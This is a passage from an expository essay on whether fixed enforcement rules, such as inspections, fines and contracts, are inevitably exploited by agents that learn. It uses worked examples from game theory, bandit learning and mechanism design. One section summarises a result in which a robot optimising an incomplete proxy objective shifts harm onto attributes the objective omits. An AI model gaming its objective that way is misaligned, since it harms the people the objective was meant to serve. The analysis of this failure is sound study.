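# Fixed enforcement rules against agents that learn: when they are exploited, when they hold, and how to keep collusion from becoming stable

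## The claim and the game it is about

An enforcement rule specifies how an authority (the enforcer) will monitor conduct and what sanction it will impose on those it catches. The enforcer announces the rule, and the people or firms subject to it (the agents) then decide whether to obey. Tax audits, ticket checks on trams and arms-control inspections all work this way.

Polinsky and Shavell (2005), in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law*, trace the theory of how agents decide whether to break a rule to the eighteenth century, and above all to Jeremy Bentham. They find almost nothing on the subject between Bentham and the economist Gary Becker, whose 1968 article revived it. That article, reprinted as *Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974), assumes that a person commits an offence if it promises more than the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. Game theorists have their own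 line of work on the subject, which *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) dates to the disarmament problems of the 1960s. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) describes an inspection game as one between an inspector with limited resources and an inspectee who has a legal obligation and an incentive to violate it.

The basic models in both traditions assume that agents already know the odds. The question here is what happens when agents have to learn the odds, and have plenty of time to do so, while the enforcement rule stays fixed. A fixed rule is one that does not change in response to how agents have adapted to it. It can involve chance, so an inspector who picks a site at random every morning for thirty years is following a fixed rule. It can also depend on an agent's record, for example by doubling the fine for a second offence, as long as the doubling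 is part of the rule from the start.

### One inspector, several sites

Most of what follows uses one small example. An agent runs a site where it can gain 10 a day by breaking a rule, for instance by dumping waste to save the cost of carting it away. Obeying gains it nothing. The fine is 40, and a violator who pays it still keeps the 10. One inspector covers several sites and can visit only one a day.

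The agent compares its gain from violating with the expected sanction, which is the probability of detection multiplied by the sanction. With five sites and a random choice among them, the probability is 0.2, the expected sanction is 8, and the net gain from violating is 10 - 8 = 2. With four sites, the probability is 0.25 and the net gain is 10 - 10 = 0. Above 0.25, obeying is better. In Polinsky and Shavell's general condition, *g* > *pf*, an agent violates only if the gain *g* exceeds the probability *p* times the fine *f*. The threshold probability is therefore *g*/*f*, here 10/40 = 0.25.

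An enforcer who cannot afford a second inspector could raise the fine instead. If the probability of inspection is 0.2, any fine above 50 makes obeying the better choice. In Polinsky and Shavell's simplest model, where agents are indifferent to risk, raising the fine is the cheaper way to deter violations, because inspectors cost money and higher fines do not. The fine should therefore be as high as the agent's wealth allows. For an agent who owns only 30, a fine of 60 deters no more than a fine of 30, so the probability of inspection must be above one third.

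The probability of detection also depends on how reliably the inspector spots violations. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calculates this for an auditor who can check 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots a deficiency in a checked control with probability 0.8. The chance of catching any given deficiency is 0.8 × 8/20 = 0.32 in one audit and 0.686 over three yearly audits. In the four-site example, an inspector who misses one violation in five lowers the probability of detection from 0.25 to 0.2, and violating yields 2 again.

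The action that pays an agent most, given the rule and what others do, is that agent's best response. At 0.2 it is to violate and at 0.3 it is to obey. A rule under which obeying is each agent's best response is incentive compatible, a notion that the Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on mechanism design credits to the economist Leonid Hurwicz in 1972. (Mechanism design is the branch of economics that starts from an outcome somebody wants and looks for rules that would produce it among people who follow their own interests.)

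All of these calculations assume that inspection is unpredictable, meaning that the agent cannot foresee its time or place. If the inspector instead visits the five sites in strict rotation, each site still gets a visit every fifth day, but the agent obeys on that day and violates on the other four, which brings in 40 every five days, or 8 a day. The table gives the average daily payoff from violating under each arrangement.

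| Sites | Share of days with a visit | Violating every day, random visits | Violating on the free days, fixed rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 0.20 | 2 | 8 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 0.33 | -3.3 | 6.7 |
| 2 | 0.50 | -10 | 5 |

Both columns of payoffs describe fixed rules, but a fixed rule need not be predictable. *Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of fare evasion, mentions a scheme in which the operator draws each day's patrol schedule at random according to given probabilities. Passengers cannot predict the day's patrol, even if the probabilities never change.

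### Commitment, time and learning

So far the enforcer has done what it announced. If it is free to do otherwise, it will prefer to stop visiting when every agent obeys, because visits cost money and find nothing. Once it stops, the agents violate, and the enforcer then does better by visiting again. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes this cycle for one inspector and one citizen. No pair of definite choices is an equilibrium, meaning a state in which each side's action is a best response to the other's.

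In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random. The inspector inspects just often enough to leave the citizen indifferent between offending and complying. With a gain of 10 and a fine of 40, that probability is again 0.25. The citizen offends just often enough to leave the inspector indifferent between inspecting and not, and that frequency depends only on the inspector's own costs and rewards. Raising the fine to 80 would therefore halve the inspection probability to 0.125 and leave the rate of offending unchanged. This is surprising after reading Becker, and it follows entirely from the enforcer's inability to commit to an inspection rate in advance.

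Commitment is the enforcer's ability to announce a rule and keep to it later, even when departing from it would then pay. Avenhaus and colleagues call an inspector with this ability a leader. In von Stengel's model, the inspector has fewer inspections than periods. When the two sides choose simultaneously, both randomise. When the inspector commits to the same random schedule, the inspectee acts legally as long as inspections remain. The inspectee is indifferent at those odds, so the result depends on how ties are broken. *Learning to Steer Learners in Games* (2025) assumes that they are broken in the leader's favour; a cautious inspector with four sites would instead aim for a probability of 0.26.

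A fixed rule can last only if the enforcer can commit to it, which is not possible in every setting. *Commitment versus Flexibility* also covers the reverse order of play, in which the offender moves first and the enforcer chooses its strategy after seeing the offence.

Agents who face the same rule repeatedly must weigh present payoffs against future ones. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of next period's payoff relative to this period's. If it is 0.9, a fine of 40 that arrives one period late counts as only 36 at the moment of the violation. With a detection probability of 0.25, the expected discounted fine is 9, so a violation that gains 10 yields 1 on average. *Optimal Dynamic Inspection* (Solan and Zhao, 2017) studies a discounted game close to the example, in which one principal can inspect at most one of two agents in each period. The principal has the leader's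 advantage and wants to minimize the discounted number of violations.

Now suppose the agent starts out knowing none of these numbers but is a no-regret learner, meaning that its average payoff approaches that of the best single action in hindsight. Over 1,000 days against the five-site inspector, violating every day would earn about 2,000 and obeying every day would earn nothing. The learner's average payoff must therefore approach 2 per day, which requires violating almost every day. Against the three-site inspector, violating every day would lose about 3,300, so the same learner ends up obeying. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) gives the general result that a no-regret learner converges to a best response in an environment that does not change.

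Collusion is coordination that raises the payoffs of a group at the expense of a third party whom the rule exists to protect. It is stable if no member gains by departing from it, given how the others would respond. In the earlier example of three sites and random visits, no agent would violate alone. Suppose, however, that whichever site gets the morning visit telephones the other two, which then violate safely for the rest of the day. Each site violates on two days in three and earns 6.7 a day on average, the same as under a fixed rotation, because the call makes the random inspection predictable. A site loses nothing by calling, and one that stopped could expect to receive no calls in future, so no site gains by dropping out.

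### Three readings of the claim

The claim at issue is that agents able to learn will eventually exploit any monitoring that never changes, inside payoffs that never change. Liu (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, gives it its present wording in the paper's closing section, "no static enforcement rule can indefinitely resist strategic adaptation by sufficiently capable learners", and calls it well known in mechanism design without offering a proof. The sentence could mean any of these:

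- (a) Agents exploit every fixed rule.
- (b) Agents exploit every fixed rule under which some available violation pays.
- (c) Every fixed rule written for a known list of actions fails once agents find an unlisted one that pays.

The wording suggests reading (a), but it is the hardest reading to believe. An agent that works out the three-site inspector's odds perfectly learns that violating loses 3.3 a day, and a cleverer agent just learns this sooner. Repetition alone does not make the rule exploitable either. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) describes strategies that constrain what an opponent can earn along any path its learning takes, and *Is Learning Effective in Dynamic Strategic Interactions?* (2025) cites a result that the many-period problem reduces to a static one if the agent's type stays the same. Defending (a) requires arguing that a profitable violation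 always exists somewhere, even if nobody has noticed it yet, which may be true but is an argument for (c).

Reading (b) is almost true by definition for a capable learner. It still matters, because rules of this kind are common and enforcers sometimes choose them on purpose. Suppose a violation gains 6 at one site and 12 at another. A detection probability of 0.25 stops the first agent but leaves the second with a profit of 2. Polinsky and Shavell show that when detection costs money, the best policy sets the expected fine somewhat below the harm, so some agents still violate even though they gain less than the harm they cause. An enforcer who follows this policy will always see some violations, and it would be strange to blame them on the rule being fixed.

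Xufeng He's *When Firms Learn to Game the Rules* (2026) simulates how learners find such profits. In its artificial market, 80 firms chose among seven strategies, from doing more than the law requires to open violation. They learned by Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of what each action pays. Two of the regimes had fixed rules, one vague and one precise enough for a machine to read. The rate of outright violations was 0.223 under the vague rule and 0.271 under the precise one. The share of firms just inside the legal limit was also higher under the precise rule, at 0.411 compared with 0.367, as was harm to consumers. But He chose the costs, and made conduct at the legal limit cheaper than solid compliance. The firms therefore found a profit that was already available, which is (b). No simulation of this kind can show how often real rules leave such profits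 available.

A firm just inside the limit breaks no rule, so its case borders on (c). The telephone call among the three sites is a clear case. The inspector's calculation covered obeying and violating without a warning, but not violating after one. The probability of detecting that last action is zero, so no fine is high enough to deter it. The firms in He's paper are weaker evidence on this point than they look, because they had all seven strategies available from the first period and discovered nothing new. The share using the strategy labelled a loophole was also lower under the precise rule, at 0.114 against 0.145.

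*Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, by Jin, Sokol and Wagman, comes closer to (c). In its model, a regulator commits to a detection technology, and a firm that has paid the sanction for one harmful practice can pay to redesign it into a modified violation, which the regulator must then detect afresh. When sanctions are limited, there are three kinds of equilibrium: the firm does harm until the regulator recognises it, redesigns repeatedly, or complies fully. So even a firm that is free to invent new violations does not always find it worth the expense. Reading (c) is conditional on agents finding a profitable unlisted action, and whether they will depends on the setting.

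The view that agents exploit every fixed rule requires (a), but the learning theorem behind it yields only (b). Those who think a well-built fixed rule can hold forever reject (a) and accept (b). They use incentive-compatible mechanisms to make every available violation unprofitable, but their position is vulnerable to (c). Those who argue for unpredictable inspections also accept (b), and their concern is how to meet its condition with one inspector instead of several. The real support for the view that rules must keep changing comes from (c), because an enforcer who could list every action in advance and set a sufficient expected sanction for each would have no reason to revise the rule while payoffs stayed the same.

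## The case that every fixed rule is eventually exploited

The best case for the claim combines a theorem with an assumption. According to the theorem, an agent that faces an unchanging rule for long enough ends up taking the most profitable action available to it. The assumption is that agents keep finding actions the rule's author never thought of, and that at least one of these actions is profitable even after the largest fine the enforcer can impose. If both hold, the rule works until an agent finds such an action. After that, agents take it almost all the time, because nobody changes the rule to prevent it.

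### A fixed rule as a bandit problem

Statisticians call the agent's problem a multi-armed bandit, after the slot machine. A gambler faces several machines with random payouts and does not know the average payout of any of them. Trying other machines to learn their averages uses up plays that could go to the machine that looks best so far. An agent under the five-site inspector chooses between obeying, which always yields 0, and violating, which yields 10 with probability 0.8 and -30 with probability 0.2. Because the rule is fixed, these odds never change, which makes the problem stationary.

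*Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer, 2002) analyses a simple strategy for such problems called UCB1. The agent tries every action once, then always takes the action with the highest score. An action's score is its average payoff so far plus a bonus for uncertainty, √(2 ln *t* / *s*), where *t* is the number of rounds played and *s* is the number of times the agent has tried that action. After 10,000 rounds, the bonus is 0.43 for an action tried 100 times and 0.06 for one tried 5,000 times. Because the bonus grows slowly while an action goes untried, the agent keeps returning to neglected actions, but less and less often.

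For payoffs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the expected number of times the agent takes an inferior action in *T* rounds is at most

8 ln *T* / gap² + 1 + π²/3,

where the gap is the difference in average payoff between the best action and the inferior one. The proof works by asking how the agent could still choose the inferior action late in the game. Either that action has been unusually lucky, or the best action has been unusually unlucky, or the inferior action's bonus still exceeds half the gap. The bonuses are large enough to make misleading runs of luck very rare, so these add only a constant to the count. The bonus falls to half the gap once the agent has tried the action 8 ln *T* / gap² times.

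In the five-site example, payoffs run from -30 to 10, so adding 30 and dividing by 40 puts them on the required 0-to-1 scale. Violating then averages 0.80 and obeying 0.75, a gap of 0.05. Over a million rounds, the bound is 3,200 × 13.8 plus about 4, or 44,200, so the agent obeys in at most about 4.4% of rounds and violates in the rest. Over 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 29,500, which is uninformative because it exceeds the number of rounds. The bound falls below the number of rounds only after about 33,300 rounds, or 91 years for an agent that decides once a day.

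The table repeats the calculation for other detection probabilities, with the same gain of 10 and fine of 40.

| Detection probability | Average payoff from violating | Better action | Cap on the inferior action, 10,000 rounds | Cap on the inferior action, 1,000,000 rounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.10 | 6 | Violate | 33% | 0.5% |
| 0.20 | 2 | Violate | none | 4.4% |
| 0.26 | -0.4 | Obey | none | none |
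| 0.33 | -3.3 | Obey | none | 1.6% |
| 0.50 | -10 | Obey | 12% | 0.2% |

The time the agent may need grows with the inverse square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the time. A rule that leaves a large profit available is exploited quickly, while one that leaves a small profit could outlast everyone it applies to. These figures are upper limits, and an agent may learn faster. In the experiments that Auer and colleagues ran over 100,000 plays, a tuned version of UCB1 did substantially better than the original, although they could not prove a bound for it. A trading program that makes a thousand decisions a day would also get through those 91 years of experience in just over a month.

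UCB1 incurs fines early to gain information that raises its earnings thousands of rounds later, and it gives every round equal weight. Many agents are less patient. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 puts only about 0.5% of the total weight on everything more than 50 rounds away, so long experiments are a bad investment. An agent who tries each action once and then always takes the one with the better average will obey forever if the inspector catches the first violation, because the average for violating is then -30. Under the five-site inspector, this will happen to at least one such agent in five, even though violating is more profitable. Field experiments would have to measure how fast people learn in practice.

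The theorem does not require an action's payoffs to be independent from round to round, as long as the expected payoff is the same whatever came before. An inspector who picks a site at random each day meets this condition, but one who visits the sites in strict rotation does not, because the payoff from violating then depends on the day. An agent that compares only "violate" with "obey" would miss the pattern. An agent that treats each five-day plan as a single action has 32 plans to compare, and under rotation each plan always pays the same. It can try them all in 160 days and then keep the best one, which is to violate on the four days without an inspection. So how badly a fixed rule does depends partly on which actions the agent compares.

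### Actions missing from the rule

An enforcer can deter the listed actions by setting a high enough expected sanction. Unlisted actions are harder to deter because no fine can take more than the agent owns. If the agent owns 40, a new practice that gains 50 is profitable even if the inspector catches it every time.

*Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (2026), a paper on online platforms, calls the move to such an action "adjacent substitution". A rule closes one route and leaves a neighbouring one open. The targeted behaviour declines, but the people behind it get what they wanted in another way, possibly one that moderators find harder to see. The paper concludes that a review is structurally weak if it checks only whether the targeted behaviour has declined. That is fair, but it describes what happens when a neighbouring route exists and is worth taking, and gives no reason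 to think that this is always the case.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) helps explain why rules have gaps. It compares people who write contracts with people who write reward functions (the formulas that score an AI system's behaviour during training). Both have to translate a goal into something they can implement, and both lose part of it. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further and calls it impossible to specify an objective completely and correctly. Even if that is true of objectives in general, an enforcement rule usually has a much narrower job. A tram operator can fine people who have no ticket without writing down everything it values.

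#### Rewarding only what one can measure

Economists have studied a closely related problem, in which an employer knows what it wants but can measure only part of it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) starts from the dispute over paying teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would drop curiosity, creative thinking and good writing in favour of the basic skills that standardised tests cover. Teachers can also do things that no pay scheme lists, and the paper mentions a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave test answers to her geography classes to improve her own performance rating.

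Their formal example is a homeowner who hires a contractor. The contractor divides attention between finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and things like courtesy and care over details, which the homeowner cannot. The job is worthless if the unmeasured tasks get no attention. The contractor does not mind doing a certain amount of work and will divide it however the homeowner asks. But a bonus for punctuality, however small, makes time spent on the measured task worth more to the contractor than time spent on the others, so all the attention goes to punctuality and the job becomes worthless. A penalty for punctuality also fails, because the contractor then spends no time on it. The best contract of this type therefore pays a fixed wage, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk.

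The same thing can happen with fines. If an inspector fines dumping in the river but cannot observe dumping in the soil, a higher fine may move the waste from the river to the soil. Whether it does depends on how the two activities interact. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that rewarding the measured task becomes more attractive when effort on it makes the unmeasured task easier. For example, a site that buys a proper waste container to protect the river will probably protect the soil as well.

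Their result supports the idea that narrow rules distort behaviour, but it doesn't cover unlisted actions, because the employer in the model knows exactly what it is failing to measure. The employer's best response is a flat wage, which is also a fixed rule. They add that an employer can restrict competing activities when it can't reward the right one. For example, an enforcer who cannot measure dumping in the soil might ban private lorries from leaving the site at night.

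#### What happens to an omitted attribute

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a theorem that looks much closer to the claim. In the paper's model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world and gives a robot an objective, called the proxy, that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources limit what the robot can achieve overall. The robot's only aim is to improve the proxy, which it does step by step.

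The theorem gives a condition under which optimising a proxy must end badly. Suppose that for every level of utility *u*, the feasible states at least as good as *u* form a compact set, which here means roughly that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to something either impossible or worse than *u*. Then for any *u*, however low, any continuous proxy that increases in the attributes it includes, and any attribute it omits, there is a floor such that if the omitted attribute can fall below it, fully optimising the proxy leaves the person with utility of *u* or less. Conversely, if the compactness condition fails, the robot can optimise some proxies for ever without this guaranteed loss.

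For example, let *r* be the quality of a river and *s* the quality of the soil beside it, with *r* + *s* no greater than 0, so that past some point improving one means worsening the other. Let total harm be e^(-*r*) + e^(-*s*), which rises steeply when either gets very bad. The site starts with a dirty river and clean soil, at *r* = -2 and *s* = 2, where harm is about 7.5. A robot told to improve only the river moves waste from the river to the soil. The incomplete objective does some good at first, since harm falls to 2 at *r* = 0 and *s* = 0. But the robot keeps moving waste, and at *r* = 3 and *s* = -3 harm is about 20. It grows without limit if the soil can keep getting worse.

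Suppose the soil cannot fall below -1. The robot then stops at *r* = 1 and *s* = -1, where harm is 3.1, and the person is still better off than at the start. Or suppose a unit of river is always worth the same as a unit of soil, so that welfare is *r* + *s*. The compactness condition then fails, and the robot can shift waste forever without reducing welfare. So an omission is disastrous only if the damage has enough room to grow and the trade gets worse as it proceeds. Both conditions are plausible in many real cases, including this one.

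A third condition, complete optimisation, is harder to apply to enforcement. The robot pushes its proxy as far as it will go, but a fine for crossing a legal limit gives an agent no reason to keep improving the river once the limit is met. What the agent does after that depends on what is profitable. Most importantly, the theorem assumes that the objective omits something the person cares about. It derives the consequences of that omission, but cannot show that every fixed rule contains one.

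Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show how to avoid the loss, and one of their remedies leaves the proxy unchanged. If the robot must keep every attribute the proxy omits at its starting level, and the proxy equals the person's true utility with those attributes held constant, then any gain in the proxy raises true utility too. They admit this is hard to implement, since the designer would have to protect many attributes without knowing what they are.

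The paper's other remedy lets the person replace the proxy at regular intervals. This guarantees improvement only if the robot wastes nothing, moves slowly compared with the interval, and always works on the attributes that currently matter most. If the robot may waste resources, the most the person can guarantee is zero improvement, by switching it off immediately. So the model supports revising objectives only under these conditions, which somebody would have to check.

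#### Goodhart and Lucas

Unlisted actions can also undermine a rule by lowering the probability of detection that the enforcer used to set the fine. Suppose nine dumpers in ten leave tyre tracks, and the three-site inspector looks for tracks. The probability of detection is 1/3 × 0.9 = 0.3 and the expected sanction is 12, enough to deter a gain of 10. Then the agents start sweeping the ground, at a cost of 1 a day, and only three in ten leave tracks. The inspector still follows the rule, but the probability of detection falls to 0.1 and the expected sanction to 4, so violating now earns 10 - 1 - 4 = 5.

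Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a statistical regularity tends to break down once policy-makers use it for control. *Goodhart’s Law and the multiple covid cock-ups*, an article from the British think tank Radix UK, describes how whatever measure of money the authorities chose as a target soon lost its relationship to incomes or inflation, because choosing it changed how bankers behaved. Goodhart pointed this out in Sydney in 1975.

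It is a good passing remark, but it only describes what tends to happen, and it applies most naturally to the agents' first reaction. If an enforcer waits until the agents are sweeping the ground, then measures detection again and sets the fine at 100, the rule already accounts for sweeping. With a 0.1 chance of detection, the expected fine is 10, which exceeds the gain of 9 that remains after the cost of sweeping. That rule fails only if the agents find another trick or have less wealth than the fine.

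Some apparent gaming may also result from better measurement. The simulation tracks what firms did separately from what the regulator's instruments recorded. When the rules were precise instead of vague, the recorded share of firms just inside the legal limit rose from 0.281 to 0.403, nearly three times the rise in the true share. A regulator who relied only on the records would have greatly overestimated how much the firms had moved.

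The Lucas critique is related to Goodhart's law but more formal. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation*, Lucas (1976) criticises fitting equations to past data and using them to predict the effects of a new policy. Those equations summarise decisions that people made taking the old policy into account. His best-known example is the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. In his model, firms produce more when prices rise faster than the firms expected. While average inflation stays at 2%, a year of 4% raises output, and an economist sees a dependable relationship. If the government then makes 4% the norm, firms come to expect it and the extra output disappears.

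In the Lucas critique, the old equation breaks because the policy changes. Estrella and Fuhrer, economists at the Federal Reserve Banks of New York and Boston, likewise write that people revise their forecasts when policy changes in a way they can observe. People often cite the critique as evidence that policies stop working once the public understands them, but this overstates it. Lucas was optimistic about rules that stay in place. He saw no hope of accurately forecasting the effects of improvised tax changes, but he thought good quantitative assessments were possible for fiscal rules built into the tax system "in a stable and well-understood way". The critique gives enforcers a reason to be cautious about estimating detection rates before a rule exists. It does not imply that a rule which already allows for people's responses will later collapse.

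### How much of the claim survives

The learning theorem also applies to rules that work. Under the three-site inspector, UCB1 violates in at most 1.6% of a million rounds. The theorem therefore supports reading (b), in which a fixed rule is exploited only if some available violation is profitable, over reading (a), in which every fixed rule fails. If a rule makes all the listed violations unprofitable, the theorem implies that the rule will hold.

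The guarantee is weaker when a rule only just deters violations. At a detection probability of 0.26, the scaled gap is 0.01, and the bound is uninformative until about 1.1 million rounds. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that an agent could keep violating the rule for a very long time, even though it would obey if it knew the odds. An enforcer who wants agents to learn to obey quickly has a reason to exceed the threshold by a wide margin.

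All the support for (a) must therefore come from unlisted actions. The bandit theorem doesn't help find them, because it covers a given set of actions that the agent tries one by one, which excludes any action nobody has thought of. The theorem also creates a difficulty for the combined argument. Unlisted actions are a serious threat when there are many things an agent might try, but the bound applies to each inferior action separately, so the total time an agent may spend on them grows with their number. Twenty-three inferior actions, each worse than the best by a scaled gap of 0.05, are enough to raise the combined cap above a million rounds. A capable agent will do much better by reasoning about which actions are promising, but that ability is an additional assumption.

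Work on incomplete contracts makes it plausible that every rule leaves some actions uncovered, but the enforcer can reduce their number by tying the fine to a result. If the fine depends on what a sensor detects in the river downstream, it applies whether the waste arrived by lorry, by pipe or by a new method. To keep dumping waste without being fined, the agent then has to defeat the sensor or put the waste somewhere else. A defence of (a) would also have to address the theory of contracts that guarantee something even against unknown actions.

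Agents need to find only one profitable gap in a fixed rule, because the rule will never change to close it. This supports the claim that every fixed rule is eventually exploited, but no record of past loopholes can show that every rule has one. The word "eventually" also makes the claim impossible to refute, because even if a rule has held for thirty years, a defender of the claim can reply that agents have not found the gap yet. A tax code probably has a gap, since it has thousands of provisions and well-paid people searching them. A ticket check on a tram is much less likely to have one, since a passenger can do only a few things.

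### Several learners under one rule

So far each agent has learned alone. If the inspector draws sites at random and each site's payoff depends only on its own conduct, the odds at one site stay the same whatever other learners do. But learners can still learn faster by sharing what they know. In He's simulation, firms copy profitable strategies from competitors, more readily when the rules are precise. Five sites that pool their records collect 33,300 days of experience in about 18 years instead of 91.

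The situation is different when one agent's conduct affects another's chance of being caught. Suppose the five-site inspector has a camera that shows which sites are dumping, and follows a fixed rule of visiting one of those sites at random each day. A lone violator is certain to be caught and loses 30. With three violators, each has a one-third chance of being caught and loses 3.3 on average. With four they break even, and with five the probability falls to 0.2 and each gains 2 on average. So no site gains by starting to dump alone, but once all five are dumping, none gains by stopping, since obeying yields 0.

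While the sites are learning, each site's odds change with the behaviour of the other four, so its problem is no longer stationary and the UCB1 bound does not apply. A site that tried dumping when few others did was fined often, and that record is a poor guide to what dumping earns when all five do it.

Other learning methods can handle shifting payoffs. *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) makes no statistical assumptions about payoffs, and Cesa-Bianchi's *Multiarmed Bandits in the Worst Case* surveys bounds on regret (the shortfall from the best single action in hindsight) that hold for any sequence of payoffs. These guarantees don't determine the outcome in the camera example. If all five sites obey, obeying is each site's best single action, and if all five dump, dumping is. No site has regret in either case, so the same fixed rule can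 hold or fail depending on how the sites behaved while they were learning.

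## The case that a fixed rule can hold for ever

An agent that learns to take its most profitable action threatens an enforcer only if that action is a violation. Mechanism designers therefore look for incentive-compatible rules, which make obeying the most profitable action, so that agents that learn better obey more reliably. The three-site inspector is a crude example. Such rules are hard to design because designers rarely know everything an agent can do, and because agents sometimes act together.

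### Building the best response into the rule

The main tool is the revelation principle, which several economists worked out in the 1970s. Suppose some rule, however complicated, leads to a certain outcome once every agent has found its best response. The authority can then reach the same outcome by asking each agent for its private information, working out what the agent would have done with that information under the old rule, and doing it on the agent's behalf. Honest reporting is now a best response, because a lie would only make the authority take an action that the agent could have taken under the old rule but chose not to.

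In a first-price auction, bidders submit sealed bids and the highest bidder pays what she bid. Suppose there are two bidders, and each knows only that the other's value for the item is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If one bids half her value, the other's best response is to do the same, so a bidder who values the item at 80 bids 40. The auctioneer could instead ask both bidders for their values and enter bids of half those amounts for them. A bidder who truthfully reports 80 then has a bid of 40 entered for her. If she reports 60, the auctioneer enters 30, which she could have bid in the original auction but didn't because 40 was her best bid.

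So the designer can work out before launch how agents will adapt to a rule, and build that adaptation into it. But the designer has to know a lot to do this. The auctioneer had to know how the values were distributed before halving anything, and an action missing from the designer's model causes the same trouble here as it did for the inspector. The principle also implies only that if some fixed rule reaches an outcome, one that rewards honesty reaches it too, which doesn't guarantee that a good rule exists.

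### Honest bidding in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. This removes the need to know how values are distributed. The table shows what a bidder who values a painting at 80 gains from three possible bids.

| Highest rival bid | Bidding 70 | Bidding 80 | Bidding 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 75 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
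| 90 | 0 | 0 | -10 |

Her bid decides whether she wins but not what she pays. Bidding below 80 changes the result only when the highest rival bid lies between her bid and 80, and then she misses a profitable purchase. Bidding above 80 changes the result only when the highest rival bid lies between 80 and her bid, and then she wins at a loss. Bidding 80 is therefore at least as good as any other bid, whatever the others do, and neither practice nor advance knowledge of her rivals' bids would help her improve on it.

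A learner might take a long time to settle on exactly 80, since bids of 79 and 80 lead to different results only when a rival bids between them. For the same reason, she loses very little by bidding 79 in the meantime.

The seller has to follow the rule as well. A seller who opens bids of 100 and 80 before the auction closes could add a fake bid of 99 and collect 99 instead of 80. Bidders who expected this would bid below their values, as they do in a first-price auction.

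### Repeating the same rule every year

An enforcer that can commit to a rule may do best to keep it, even though it learns about the agent over time. Baron and Besanko (1984), in *Regulation Information in a continuing Relationship*, study a regulator that can commit to a policy for its whole relationship with a firm that has private information about its costs. Laffont and Tirole (1988), in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts*, cite them for the case where the firm's costs never change. Over two periods, the regulator "offers twice the same scheme", which is the scheme that would be best for a single period.

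A small example shows why. Each year a town hires a firm to cart away up to two loads of waste. The first load is worth 12 to the town and the second is worth 8. The firm's cost is either 2 or 6 a load, with equal probability, and only the firm knows which. If the town offers 12 for two loads, the firm accepts whatever its cost, and the town gains 8. The town does better by letting the firm choose between two loads for 8 and one load for 6. A low-cost firm earns 4 either way and carts two loads if it breaks the tie in the town's favour. A high-cost firm would lose 4 on two loads, so it carts one and breaks even. The town gains 12 from a low-cost firm and 6 from a high-cost firm, or 9 on average, and no other one-year rule does better.

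After the first year the town knows the firm's cost. If the firm carted only one load, its cost must be high, and the town is doing without a second load that is worth 8 and costs 6. The town would therefore like to offer 12 for two loads the next year. But a low-cost firm can anticipate this and pose as a high-cost firm, earning 4 in the first year and 8 in the second. To prevent that, the town has to let a low-cost firm earn 12 over the two years instead of 8.

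| Town's policy over two years | Town keeps, high-cost firm | Town keeps, low-cost firm | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat the one-year rule | 12 | 24 | 18 |
| Buy the second load once the cost is known | 14 | 20 | 17 |

The same reasoning works for any two-year plan. Suppose the town has only one year and tosses a coin to decide whether to apply the plan's terms for year one or year two. Each possible report earns the firm, on average, half of what it would earn under the full plan, so the firm's best report stays the same. The town also gets, on average, half its two-year total. If the plan beat two repetitions of the best one-year rule, the coin toss would beat the best one-year rule in a single year, which is impossible by definition.

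This result depends on both the unchanging cost and the commitment. When Baron and Besanko let costs change over time, the best policy depends on how much information from one period reveals about later ones. If the firm's cost is drawn independently each year, Laffont and Tirole report that the best plan is fully efficient from the second year on, because the firm knows no more than the town about its later costs when it signs. This plan is still a fixed rule, even though its terms differ from year to year, because the town writes the whole schedule at the start. A town that cannot commit does worse, because an efficient firm will hide its low costs for fear of tougher terms later.

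A second paper from the same year, *Regulation, Asymmetric Information, and Auditing* (Baron and Besanko, 1984), has a rule that looks more like enforcement. The regulator audits the firm when the firm reports high costs, and orders a refund to consumers if the audit finds costs lower than expected. The regulator decides in advance how it will respond to each report.

### Paying for results when the methods are unknown

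The town knew both of the costs its firm might have. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, drops this kind of assumption and studies a problem close to the objection about unlisted actions. A principal pays an agent according to output. She knows some of the agent's possible actions, but there may be others, and she has no idea how likely they are. She therefore judges each contract by the worst result it could give her. Carroll proves that by this standard no contract is better than the best linear one, which pays the agent a fixed share of output.

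He illustrates the guarantee with an agent who receives one third of output and has a known action that would earn him 400. The agent will choose an unknown action only if it earns him at least 400. The principal always receives twice what she pays him, so she gets at least 800 even if she knows nothing about his other options.

To see what can go wrong with other contracts, suppose a town hires a contractor to pull scrap metal out of a river. The known method costs him 25 and recovers scrap worth 50 or 150, with equal probability. The town could pay a bonus of 30 whenever the scrap is worth at least 50, or it could pay half the value of the scrap. The bonus looks cheaper, since the town would keep 70 on average instead of 50. Then the contractor discovers a spot under a bridge where he can fish at no cost, with a one-in-five chance of finding scrap worth 50 and otherwise finding nothing.

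| Contract | Contractor's gain, known method | Contractor's gain, under the bridge | What the town keeps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bonus of 30 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Half share | 25 | 5 | 50 |

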